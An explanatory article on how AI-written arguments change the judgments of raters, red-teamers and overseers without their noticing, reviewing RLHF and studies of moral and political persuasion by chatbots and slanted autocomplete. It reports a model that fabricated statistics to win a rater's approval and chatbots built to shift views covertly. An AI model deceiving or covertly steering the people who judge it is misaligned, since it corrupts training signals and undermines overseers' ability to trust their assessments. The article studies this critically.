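# Unnoticed influence of AI-written arguments on the people who judge them

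## What is unnoticed influence, and who judges the output of AI models?

In research on artificial intelligence, unnoticed influence occurs when a text changes a person's judgment and the person doesn't notice the text's slant, doesn't notice the change, or underestimates its size. The texts come from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of their readers are reading in order to judge them. Developers pay people to score a model's answers, and the scores help determine how later versions of the model will write. An argument that sways a scorer without the scorer noticing can therefore affect those later versions.

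For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to check a model's answers to questions about long passages. One question was about open-access journals, which anyone can read for free, and the effect of redirecting funds. The model chose the answer that publishers would end up with more money and supported it with what looked like quotations from the passage, including a claim that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. The rater approved the answer, writing, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The answer was wrong, and Wen and colleagues class the statistics as fabricated. The rater had the passage on the same screen, but passages in this test ran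 to about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 4,000 words) and the time limit was three minutes.

That note shows no doubt or sense of having been led. The rater looked at some evidence and drew a conclusion, which is also what forming your own opinion feels like. But one typed line is weak evidence of what someone believed about their own reasoning, and other researchers have asked people about this directly.

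### Who judges, and where the judgment goes

Raters, red-teamers and overseers all judge the output of AI models. A *rater* scores or compares outputs, and developers use the scores to train or evaluate the model. A *red-teamer* tries to make a model misbehave, often over a long conversation, and decides whether its output counts as a failure. Those findings go to the people who write safety assessments and fix the model. An *overseer* has the authority to approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Examples include an engineer who accepts a code change written by an AI agent and an executive who signs off on a release. Because an overseer's decision doesn't pass through a dataset first, a mistake takes effect immediately.

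Documents from the AI developer Anthropic show all of these people at work. In a passage of its Claude Opus 4.8 system card, reproduced by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, Anthropic describes hiring workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", which covers both rating and red-teaming. In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it states that its test results informed the decision to deploy the model under a particular tier of safeguards. Overseers made that decision based partly on what other people had concluded from reading the model's output.

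About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). That is an average of more than 2,600 exchanges a person. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating a fixed set of answers. The judge is therefore often also the person talking to the model, and the usual picture of a rater marking two finished texts is out of date for much of this work.

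Seniority alone does not remove the problem. Developers commonly spot-check a few outputs to see whether a model has really improved. Wen and colleagues warn that a developer reading a persuasive wrong answer is in much the same position as the rater, but they did not test developers.

### How a rating becomes training

Developers use human ratings to train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model that already writes fluent text, have it produce two answers to the same prompt, and ask a rater which is better. Comparisons work better than marks out of ten because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, they help with inconsistency in the scores people assign.

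Human comparisons cost money, so developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a learned proxy for human preference. The reward model gives every answer a score r, and a standard formula converts the gap between two scores into a predicted probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

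If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A leads by one point, its chance rises to about 73%, and if it leads by three points, to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Then the original model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the original model towards text that scores well. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

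Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: whether an answer is correct, which usually takes experts with no time limit to establish; the verdict of an ordinary rater in a hurry; and the score from the reward model, which stands in for the rater during training. Developers want correct answers, but they optimise the reward model's score. In the open-access example, the rater judged an incorrect answer to be correct, and a reward model that learned from many such verdicts would give high scores to confident prose with figures in it. The formula has no term for why the rater preferred an answer, so a preference is recorded in the same way whether a good reason or an invented statistic produced it. How repeated training on such preferences changes a model is a separate empirical question.

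### Three things "unnoticed" can mean

People may fail to notice that a text is slanted, fail to notice that it changed their view, or notice the change but underestimate it. Researchers have to ask about these separately because one does not imply another. For example, a reader can recognise an advertisement and still be sure it had no effect on her. Another reader can say that a one-sided text changed her mind but believe it was a fair summary.

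Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked participants both of the simpler questions. Participants wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those who used the assistant then said how far they agreed that its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", which concerns the slant, and whether it had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument", which concerns the change.

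Underestimation is harder to measure, because nobody can observe what a particular person would have thought without reading the text. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, worked around this problem in an experiment on the trolley problem, a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save five. They gave people advice for or against the sacrifice, recorded their judgments, and then asked whether they would have judged the same way without the advice. The answer gives a person's *hypothetical judgment*, which is the judgment they say they would have made had they not read the advice.

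Suppose 70% of people who read advice in favour of the sacrifice endorse it, compared with 40% of those who read advice against it. The difference of 30 percentage points is the *influence gap*. Because people were randomly assigned to the advice, the two groups would have given about the same answers without it. If people can correctly judge how they would have answered without the advice, the gap between the groups' hypothetical answers should be about zero. If that gap is 20 points, people have accounted for only a third of the influence. If it is still 30, the group as a whole has accounted for none of it. The method measures how much a group misjudges the influence on it but cannot identify which members are mistaken.

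### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

"Influence" is the broadest of these words and covers any change in judgment that a text causes, intended or not, for better or worse. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the listener room to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception, which deliberately causes a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons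 that they can inspect and reject.

Several definitions of manipulation include the target's lack of awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum go further and hold that manipulation is hidden influence. If they were right, unnoticed influence and manipulation would be nearly the same thing.

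Unnoticed influence and manipulation are different things, and either can occur without the other. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, substantially revised 2026) lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as awkward cases for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows what is going on, yet most people would call the nagging manipulative. Many of the definitions that the encyclopedia surveys also require the manipulator to have an intention, and a language model may have none. Jakesch and colleagues observe that a model "may be opinionated by accident", with leanings that are a by-product of how somebody built it. In the open-access example, the model invented statistics although the researchers who trained it had not asked it to.

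Unnoticed influence can also be benign. Someone might read an accurate fact, revise her view, and a week later be convinced she had always thought so. "Unnoticed" describes what the person knows about her own judgment, whereas "manipulation" describes how someone or something changed it. Akbulut and colleagues hold that the process of manipulation harms its target even if the target ends up no worse off, which makes sense when the concern is respect for the individual. Someone who relies on a rater's scores is concerned more narrowly with whether the scores depend on the quality of the answers or on the skill of the arguments attached to them.

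### Why it matters whether the judge notices

A judge who knows that a text has influenced her can correct for it by looking up a quotation, asking for the opposing case, or lowering her confidence. To do this well, she needs to know the direction of the influence and roughly how large it was. If she misses the text's slant, she does not know which way to correct, and if she does not notice that her view has changed, she sees nothing to correct. If she notices the change but underestimates it, she corrects too little and may then feel safer than she should.

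Knowing that a machine wrote the text does not supply this information. In the trolley experiment, the advice had almost the same effect whether or not people knew that it came from a chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) instead tested a warning about what the machine is trying to do. Randomly chosen participants saw a general warning before they talked to a model that tried to shift their views, and in one of the studies a further group also learned the model's specific motives. As the title states, the intervention helped, though how much such warnings help is a separate question. A judge who notices that her view has changed can check whether the argument was sound, and if it was, she should keep the new view.

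The case is stronger for an organisation, because its usual remedy for unreliable raters is to hire more of them, and that does not remove an influence they all share. Suppose each score equals the true quality of an answer, plus a personal error, plus an effect of the answer's rhetoric that is the same for every rater. When a developer averages the scores of 100 independent raters, the typical personal error shrinks to a tenth of its former size, but the shared effect does not shrink. The raters will also agree with one another, and a manager may well take their agreement as a sign of quality. If raters report that long answers or confident statistics tend to persuade them, the developer can adjust for length, have someone check the statistics, or send those items to an expert. Without such reports, the developer needs an independent measure of correctness to find the problem, and no inexpensive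 one exists for many of the tasks that people now give to models.

### How experiments measure influence

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with *random assignment*, in which chance decides who reads what, so the groups differ beforehand only by luck. Jakesch and colleagues randomly gave writers an assistant that favoured social media, one that opposed it, or none.

The people with no assistant formed the *control group*, whose answers show what happens without the influence under study. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 2,004 people, the control group saw a mock page of search results with no AI summary. The meaning of the comparison depends on what the control group saw. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favored one side, as their model did. The difference between the groups in that study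 therefore measures what a conversation adds to slanted information, but excludes the effect of the slanted information alone.

Studies often report results in *percentage points*, the difference between two percentages. If support for a policy rises from 40% to 50%, it has gone up by ten percentage points, or by 25% of its starting level, and headline writers tend to use the larger figure. Points on an attitude scale are a different measure. Simon reports a British study of more than 42,000 people in which talking to a model moved attitudes by around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100 and was 41% to 52% more effective than reading a single written message. Those figures imply that the written message moved attitudes by about seven points, about three fewer than conversation did. We can't tell from them how many people changed sides.

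Researchers use *Cohen's d* to compare results from studies that use different scales. It is the difference between two averages divided by the *standard deviation*, which measures how widely answers typically spread around their average. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, for example, people looked at groups of faces and said whether they were more sad or more happy. They answered "more sad" 52.23% of the time at first and 49.23% of the time in later rounds. This difference of three percentage points has a d of 0.31, which implies a standard deviation of nearly ten points. If the answers had varied half as much, the same difference would have given a d of about 0.6.

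## Does moral advice from a model change people's judgments, and do they know it?

On 14 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel and colleagues asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They reworded the question slightly and started a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers on each side and, a week later, showed them to people as advice. OpenAI has since replaced that version of ChatGPT, so its inconsistency is now only of historical interest, but the experiment is still useful because it concerns the people who read the advice.

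### The trolley experiment

*The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), a preprint, reports an experiment with 1,851 recruits, US residents who earned $1.25 for about five minutes' work. Each read one of two versions of the trolley problem, with advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can save them by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor". Two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two sources and three versions of each answer made 24 conditions, and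 the researchers assigned each participant to one at random. The questionnaire, which is printed with the preprint, showed the dilemma, the advice and the question on one screen, so nobody gave a judgment before reading the advice.

The advice shifted judgments in both dilemmas, and in the bridge dilemma it changed which view the majority held. When the researchers named ChatGPT as the source, 63% of those who read advice in favour of the sacrifice thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25% of those who read advice against it, an influence gap of 38 percentage points. When they named the moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%, a gap of 55 points.

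Krügel and colleagues describe the effect as almost the same for both sources, which is accurate for the switch dilemma but overstates the similarity for the bridge. There, the two gaps differ by 17 points, with a p-value of 0.054, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in twenty. Naming ChatGPT may well have weakened the advice on the bridge, though it clearly left most of the effect in place.

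The researchers then asked people whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. That figure alone doesn't show that they were wrong, because many of them had read advice that agreed with them. But the judgments people said they would have made without advice still differed according to the advice they had read, and the difference was statistically significant for both dilemmas and both sources. It was noticeably smaller than in their actual judgments only among people who had read the moral advisor's view of the bridge dilemma, who seem to have recognised part of the influence. Among people advised by ChatGPT, the researchers detected no such recognition at the group level.

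Participants trusted each other's judgment less than their own. Only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same way without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

### The people who dropped out of the analysis

All of these percentages come from 767 people, or 41% of those recruited. After giving their judgments, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about who had advised them and what the advice was. The researchers analysed only those who answered both correctly. This was sensible, since we can't learn much about the effect of advice from people who never took it in. The researchers had also preregistered the rule, meaning that they recorded it before collecting any data, so they could not have picked it because it improved the results.

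Random assignment makes the groups comparable when people read the advice, but excluding those who fail a later test can undo this if the advice affects who passes. Someone who disagrees with the advice, for example, might fail because she skimmed it or later remembered it as closer to her own view. This is the main problem, and preregistration doesn't solve it.

Suppose the advice has no effect, and 45% of people approve of pushing the stranger. Suppose also that everyone who agrees with the advice remembers it correctly, but only half of those who disagree do. Of 100 people advised to push, all 45 who approve pass the test, along with about 27 of the 55 who don't approve, so approval among those who remain is 62%. Of 100 people advised not to push, all 55 who disapprove pass, along with about 22 of the 45 who approve, so approval is 29%. The exclusions alone produce this 33-point difference.

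There is no evidence that memory worked this way in the experiment, and the assumption is deliberately harsh. But the example loses only a quarter of its participants, while the real experiment lost 59%. The same problem could also affect the finding about awareness. Nobody in the example was influenced, so everyone who says "I would have judged the same way" is right, but the hypothetical judgments still differ by 33 points. Analyzing all 1,851 recruits would avoid the problem, but it would include people who paid no attention.

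Other studies that kept most of their participants have also found that advice moves moral judgments. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to your uncle for the agreed $200 after a stranger online offers $300. Their first experiment kept 189 of 202 British participants. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read unselfish advice. Whether the advice supposedly came from ChatGPT or from a philosopher with a doctorate made no detectable difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable. Wolff likewise found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers across the four studies of a doctoral dissertation.

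In their second experiment, Landes and colleagues asked 490 people for a judgment before and after receiving advice. In between, participants tried out either a helpful or an absurd version of an "AdviceAI". The absurd version told someone whose teammates were slacking to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated it very poorly, but when it then gave a sensible-looking recommendation about the laptop or a used car, they shifted their judgments about as much as people who got the same advice from the helpful version. Among people who had used the helpful version, selfish advice moved answers about 18 points in the selfish direction, and unselfish advice moved them about 6 points the other way.

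These people knew the adviser was an AI system, and half of them had just watched it perform badly. Asking people how much they trust an adviser is evidently a poor way to predict its influence on them. In *A moral Turing test*, people tended to agree more with moral justifications written by AI, particularly in complex scenarios, but they also agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written. They were often wrong about who wrote a justification, which is different from failing to notice that their own view had changed.

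### Decisions that advice did not move

In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) repeated the trolley experiment in Japan and added two practical decisions. Each of the 1,814 participants read a recommendation written by GPT-4, which Ikeda attributed to either ChatGPT or a human expert. A separate group of 111 people had answered without advice a few weeks earlier. The American experiment had no such group, so it could not show whether advice for the sacrifice, advice against it, or both had changed people's judgments.

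In the switch dilemma, where 50.5% of people without advice approved of the sacrifice, advice moved judgments in both directions. In the bridge dilemma, where 22.5% approved, it had no significant effect, which contradicts the most dramatic result of the American study. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not shift a judgment driven by a strong negative emotion, and that Japanese participants may have been especially resistant to talk of pushing someone off a bridge. The American study's exclusions might also explain the difference. Ikeda analysed all 1,814 participants, including any who had barely read the advice, so if the American exclusions inflated the gap, we would expect a smaller one in Japan.

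The practical decisions also gave mixed results. Participants chose between ¥90,000 now and ¥100,000 in a year. An expert's advice could sway them in either direction. ChatGPT's advice could sway them towards waiting, but its advice to take the smaller sum now had no effect. Participants also chose between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. Advice favouring the man led more of them to choose him, but advice favouring the woman changed little. Ikeda attributes this to the persistence of stereotypes. A simpler explanation is that nearly four in five people who received no advice chose the woman, so advice favouring her had few people left to persuade.

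Ikeda also found that people who struggle with decisions and tend to second-guess them were more susceptible to influence, while trust in AI made no difference. But Ikeda counted people as influenced if their answer differed from the one they said they would have given without advice. Anyone influenced without noticing would therefore count as uninfluenced, and people who second-guess their decisions may just be more willing to admit that the advice changed their answer.

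### Does the argument do the persuading?

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether ChatGPT's influence depended on its arguments in a follow-up on the bridge dilemma, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). Some people read a recommendation with an argument, and others read the recommendation alone. The analysis covers 1,269 people and again leaves out those who could not identify the advice and its source afterwards.

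When the advice included an argument and was attributed to ChatGPT, 70% of those advised to push the stranger thought pushing was right, compared with 27% of those advised not to, which is close to the original result. Removing the argument or attributing the advice to a moral advisor hardly changed these percentages. The groups advised to push averaged about 170 people, so a difference of several points could have gone undetected. The argument may therefore have had some effect, but it can't account for most of the 43-point gap.

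The researchers explain the result as rationalisation, in which people adopt the recommendation and then come to see it as reasonable. The published version, *Justification optional*, proposes that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape from a moral dilemma". Both options in the bridge dilemma are awful, and any recommendation lets people stop deliberating.

Landes and colleagues reached much the same result independently, with a better control for length. A bare recommendation is shorter than an argued one, so they padded it with a neutral restatement of the dilemma. In their third experiment, 663 people first gave a judgment and then read selfish advice backed by good reasons, no reasons or ridiculous ones. One ridiculous reason for taking the higher price was that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. Good reasons moved people no further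 than the padded recommendation, which moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. Ridiculous reasons moved answers about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backfire and advise caution about it. They conclude that people go along with a recommendation that seems good enough and check it only for obvious problems.

People did notice the quality of the reasons. They rated the adviser with good reasons as more trustworthy than the one with none, and said they were more willing to follow it, but its advice had no greater effect on their judgments. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to what had persuaded people. The researchers also asked whether people would have answered the same way regardless of the advice, and the replies did not differ between the three groups. The three kinds of advice changed people's judgments by roughly similar amounts,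 though not in the same direction, so the replies would have been similar even if people had accurately recognized the influence.

This evidence makes it harder to trust people's reports that "I read the argument and it convinced me." Even if someone did read the argument and it was good, the recommendation alone might have changed her judgment just as much. If so, she is mistaken about what changed her judgment, even though she noticed the change.

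One experiment provides contrary evidence. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's studies, in which people go along with a group that is plainly wrong. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas. Some participants first heard actors on a video call give their answers. Others heard what they believed was an autonomous AI system, but was actually a researcher playing recorded messages in a robotic voice on cue. For one group the "AI" gave only its answer, and for another it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. A control group answered alone. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors and the "AI" gave answers that went against ordinary moral opinion.

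Hearing the AI's reasons made people conform much more. On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, the group that heard reasons averaged 1.23 and the group that heard only answers averaged 1.56 (d = 0.80). The average with a human majority was 1.12, not significantly different from the average with the AI that gave reasons. In the interviews, people who had heard only answers dismissed the system as soulless or badly trained.

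The two sets of results may fit together if people follow advice unless something looks wrong. An unpopular moral verdict from a robotic voice would look wrong, and citing an ethical principle may be enough to reassure them. This can't be the whole explanation, because most people also find pushing the stranger repugnant, yet a recommendation to push still worked without an argument in the trolley follow-up. So far, an argument seems unnecessary in written advice about a familiar dilemma but helpful when the recommendation would otherwise seem like an error.

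Venerina and colleagues also had each participant answer aloud and then write an answer on a private form. The spoken and written answers differed 56% of the time among participants facing the human majority, but only 2.6% of the time among those facing the AI that gave reasons. People were evidently going along with the other humans while keeping their own opinion, and felt no need to do the same for a machine. The researchers conclude that the AI's reasoning had genuinely changed people's moral judgments. That goes a little too far, because matching answers rule out pretence but would also come from people who never changed their minds. The AI that gave no reasons had much less influence, and the answers differed only 0.8% of the time there.

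The interviews offer suggestive evidence about whether people noticed the AI's influence. One participant who had heard the AI's reasons noticed it, acknowledging "something of a hint," but still felt sole ownership of the decision: "I felt that the authorship was mine." The researchers interviewed about 20 people per group and present the quotations only as illustrations.

### Conversation and lasting change

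An answer given right after reading advice might reflect only the last thing someone read. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied conversations and followed people for two weeks. Their 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated the immorality of eight scenarios from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. The chatbot tried to shift the rating without saying so in four of the conversations, and made small talk about subjects such as cats and dogs in the other four.

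The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Average ratings moved in the direction it argued for. Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and 6.81 at the follow-up. For the 26 people in the analysis of stricter judgments, average ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Average ratings barely changed after small talk.

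Even without persuasion, high ratings would tend to fall and low ones to rise, an effect called *regression to the mean*. Someone who rates a scenario 8 one day may usually think of it as a 7, and their second rating will probably be closer to 7. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would tend to drift anyway. The small-talk average doesn't correct for this drift, because the falls in high ratings and the rises in low ones cancel out.

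Teng and colleagues address this in their supplement by splitting the small-talk ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither set changed significantly over the five minutes of conversation, while the ratings that the chatbot had targeted did. The immediate effect therefore remains significant, clearly for strictness (p = 0.008) and only just for leniency (p = 0.045). But discussion alone may have contributed to the effect, because it gave people a reason to reconsider the scenario, while people who chatted about cats could simply repeat their first answer. A chatbot that discussed the scenario without taking a side would have made a better comparison.

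The evidence that the change lasted is weaker. By the follow-up, the small-talk ratings that started above 5 had also fallen significantly, as regression to the mean predicts. The targeted ratings held steady over the same period, which the researchers take as evidence of persistence, but this means the difference between the two sets was shrinking. To show a lasting effect, they would need to compare the total change from the first rating to the last in both sets, but their check starts from the second rating. For strictness, even that comparison was not significant (p = 0.12).

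Their evidence that people were unaware is even weaker. After each conversation, participants rated how likeable and how convincing the chatbot was, and the persuasive chatbot scored about the same as the one that made small talk. The researchers conclude that participants did not notice the influence. But people can like a chatbot while knowing that it is trying to change their minds, and it's hard to say what "convincing" means for small talk about pets. Asking participants directly whether the chatbot had been pushing a view would have provided much better evidence.

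Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test of lasting change in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They randomly assigned people to talk to a version of GPT-4o set up to reason either from moral rules or from consequences. Regression to the mean would affect both groups equally, so it can't explain a difference between them.

The researchers measured people's leanings with 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them the harm produces a greater benefit, so rules and consequences pull in different directions. In the other ten the benefit is too small to justify the harm, and both approaches reject it. In the standard version of this method, if a person rejects the harm in a share C of the dilemmas where the approaches agree and a share I of those where they conflict, her scores are:

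Utilitarian leaning: U = C − I

Rule-based leaning: D = I / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten agreeing dilemmas and four of the ten conflicting ones has U = 0.5 and D = 0.8. The method measures the two leanings separately, so a person can score high on both. It cannot produce a D score for a perfect utilitarian, because U = 1 makes the second formula divide by zero, and the researchers removed the few participants who answered that way.

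In the first experiment, 124 people completed the dilemmas alone, discussed each one with their assigned model a week later, and completed them alone again two weeks after that. Each model strengthened the leaning it was set up to express and had little effect on the other. On a standardised scale centred on zero, the rule-based leaning of people who talked to the rule-based model rose from −0.23 to 0.60, then fell to 0.37 by the end. The utilitarian leaning of the other group rose from −0.24 to 0.60, then fell to 0.44. The differences between the groups were large immediately after the conversations (d = 0.90 for the rule-based leaning and 0.98 for the utilitarian one) and moderate two weeks later (0.53 and 0.73).

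Lyu and colleagues take the persistence as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. But the participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. The second experiment helps address this problem because it also asked about issues the models had never discussed. After the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation, a ban on most private gun ownership and the legalisation of euthanasia. A control group had answered the dilemmas without a model. The rule-based model strengthened people's rule-based leaning, and people with a stronger leaning of this kind were less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. The utilitarian model had no comparable effect.

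The model's effect on policy views is less certain than its effect on moral leanings. The researchers estimated the effect on policy views by multiplying how far the model shifted a person's moral leaning by how closely that leaning was associated with opposition to the policy. Random assignment supports the first estimate but not the second, since people with strong moral rules may oppose these policies for other reasons.

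If the effect on policy views is real, the people affected would find it particularly hard to notice. A participant who had discussed dilemmas about harm and then opposed compulsory organ donation would have little reason to connect the two, because the model had never mentioned the policy. Lyu and colleagues measured people's views on the policies, but it is still unknown whether anyone made that connection.

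## Do models shift political opinions without people noticing?

People who ask a chatbot about a moral dilemma know they are getting advice. Autocomplete is less conspicuous because it only offers to finish a sentence they have already begun. Jakesch and colleagues gave their autocomplete assistant a hidden slant in the 2023 experiment about social media, and some of the same researchers have since used the method on openly political questions.

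### Writing with a slanted assistant

The 1,506 American participants each wrote at least five sentences in a mock Reddit discussion. Whenever someone with an assistant paused for three-quarters of a second, GPT-3 suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word with the tab key. The researchers slanted the suggestions by adding a hidden instruction to the text before it reached the model. They had to repeat the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because GPT-3 otherwise drifted towards whatever the writer was arguing. Crowd workers who labelled a sample of the full-sentence suggestions judged that 86% supported the intended side.

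People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. Convenience explains some of this, since people who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant more closely than those who took four to six minutes. A survey after the writing task is better evidence of opinion, because the assistant did not suggest answers to it. In the survey, 45% of people who had used the assistant that favoured social media said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19).

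Few people objected to the slant. Among those who shared the assistant's opinion, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Among those who held the opposite opinion, 30% disagreed, but more than half agreed. About 34% of the first group and 20% of the second said the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. As in the trolley experiment, many of those who denied any influence could have been right, because opinion can shift by ten percentage points even if nine in ten people keep theirs.

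Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the writing task to ask participants what they had believed before it, because people asked earlier might have felt committed to their answers. These recollections had shifted too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Because participants were randomly assigned, the groups' real earlier opinions should have been about the same, so some people had apparently misremembered their earlier opinions as closer to their new ones. This is some of the best evidence in the study that people did not notice their opinions changing, though the researchers mention it only as a flaw in their measure.

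Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues then studied more contested subjects in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026. Their two experiments involved 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose. On a five-point scale, people who had received the suggestions were nearly half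 a point more in favour of testing than those who had written unaided.

The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant, so the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the assistant's effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues think the assistant also worked by leading people to write in a more biased way. That is plausible, but some of the difference may come from attention, because a list is easy to skim, whereas a suggestion appears just when the writer is looking for the next sentence.

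Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. These people selected themselves, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable than the main result. The comparison probably understates how far they moved, though, because people who disagreed with the assistant in the 2023 experiment accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened here, those who accepted nothing started out further from the assistant's position than the average participant. Someone who saw only a log of accepted suggestions would conclude that the assistant had not influenced these writers.

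The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so it did not have to rely on their memory. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a participant who was asked whether the death penalty should be illegal. The participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that it should be, because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while those of the control group did not change.

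About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments, Dolan reports.

The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they started writing and debriefed others immediately afterwards. They expected this to reduce the shift, but neither measure did. The failure of the debriefing is more surprising, because those participants had just learned that the assistant was biased and could still have adjusted their answers. Either they did not think their opinion had changed, or they knew it had and were happy with the new one. Only the first would be unnoticed influence, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

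Warnings may sometimes work, since the literacy message described earlier did reduce political persuasion. Science News compares this warning to the standard disclaimer that a chatbot can make mistakes, which many users have probably learned to ignore. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so it's unclear how long the new opinions lasted.

### People who spot the slant

People who notice for themselves that a model is biased might resist it better than people who read a disclaimer. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They had 299 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, talk with a version of GPT-3.5 chosen at random to have a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. They didn't tell participants beforehand that the model might be biased.

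In one task, participants played a city mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it. Democrats who had talked to the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5 points. Republicans who had talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0 points. These substantial changes came after a handful of messages and went against the participants' own party.

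The results were more mixed on the other task, which concerned obscure issues such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The conservative model reduced support for liberal causes in both parties, but the liberal model raised it no more than the neutral model did. One reason is that the neutral model had also moved people in a liberal direction, even though it usually refused to take sides when the researchers gave it a political questionnaire. An assistant can evidently shift opinions without a deliberate slant.

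Afterwards, 54% of people who had used a slanted model said that it was likely or definitely biased. That is far more than in the autocomplete experiments, perhaps because Fisher and colleagues asked about bias outright. It is hard to know how many of these people had really noticed the bias, since some people will call any chatbot biased if a researcher raises the possibility. It would help to know how often users of the neutral model gave the same answer, but the analysis included all of those users whatever they had answered.

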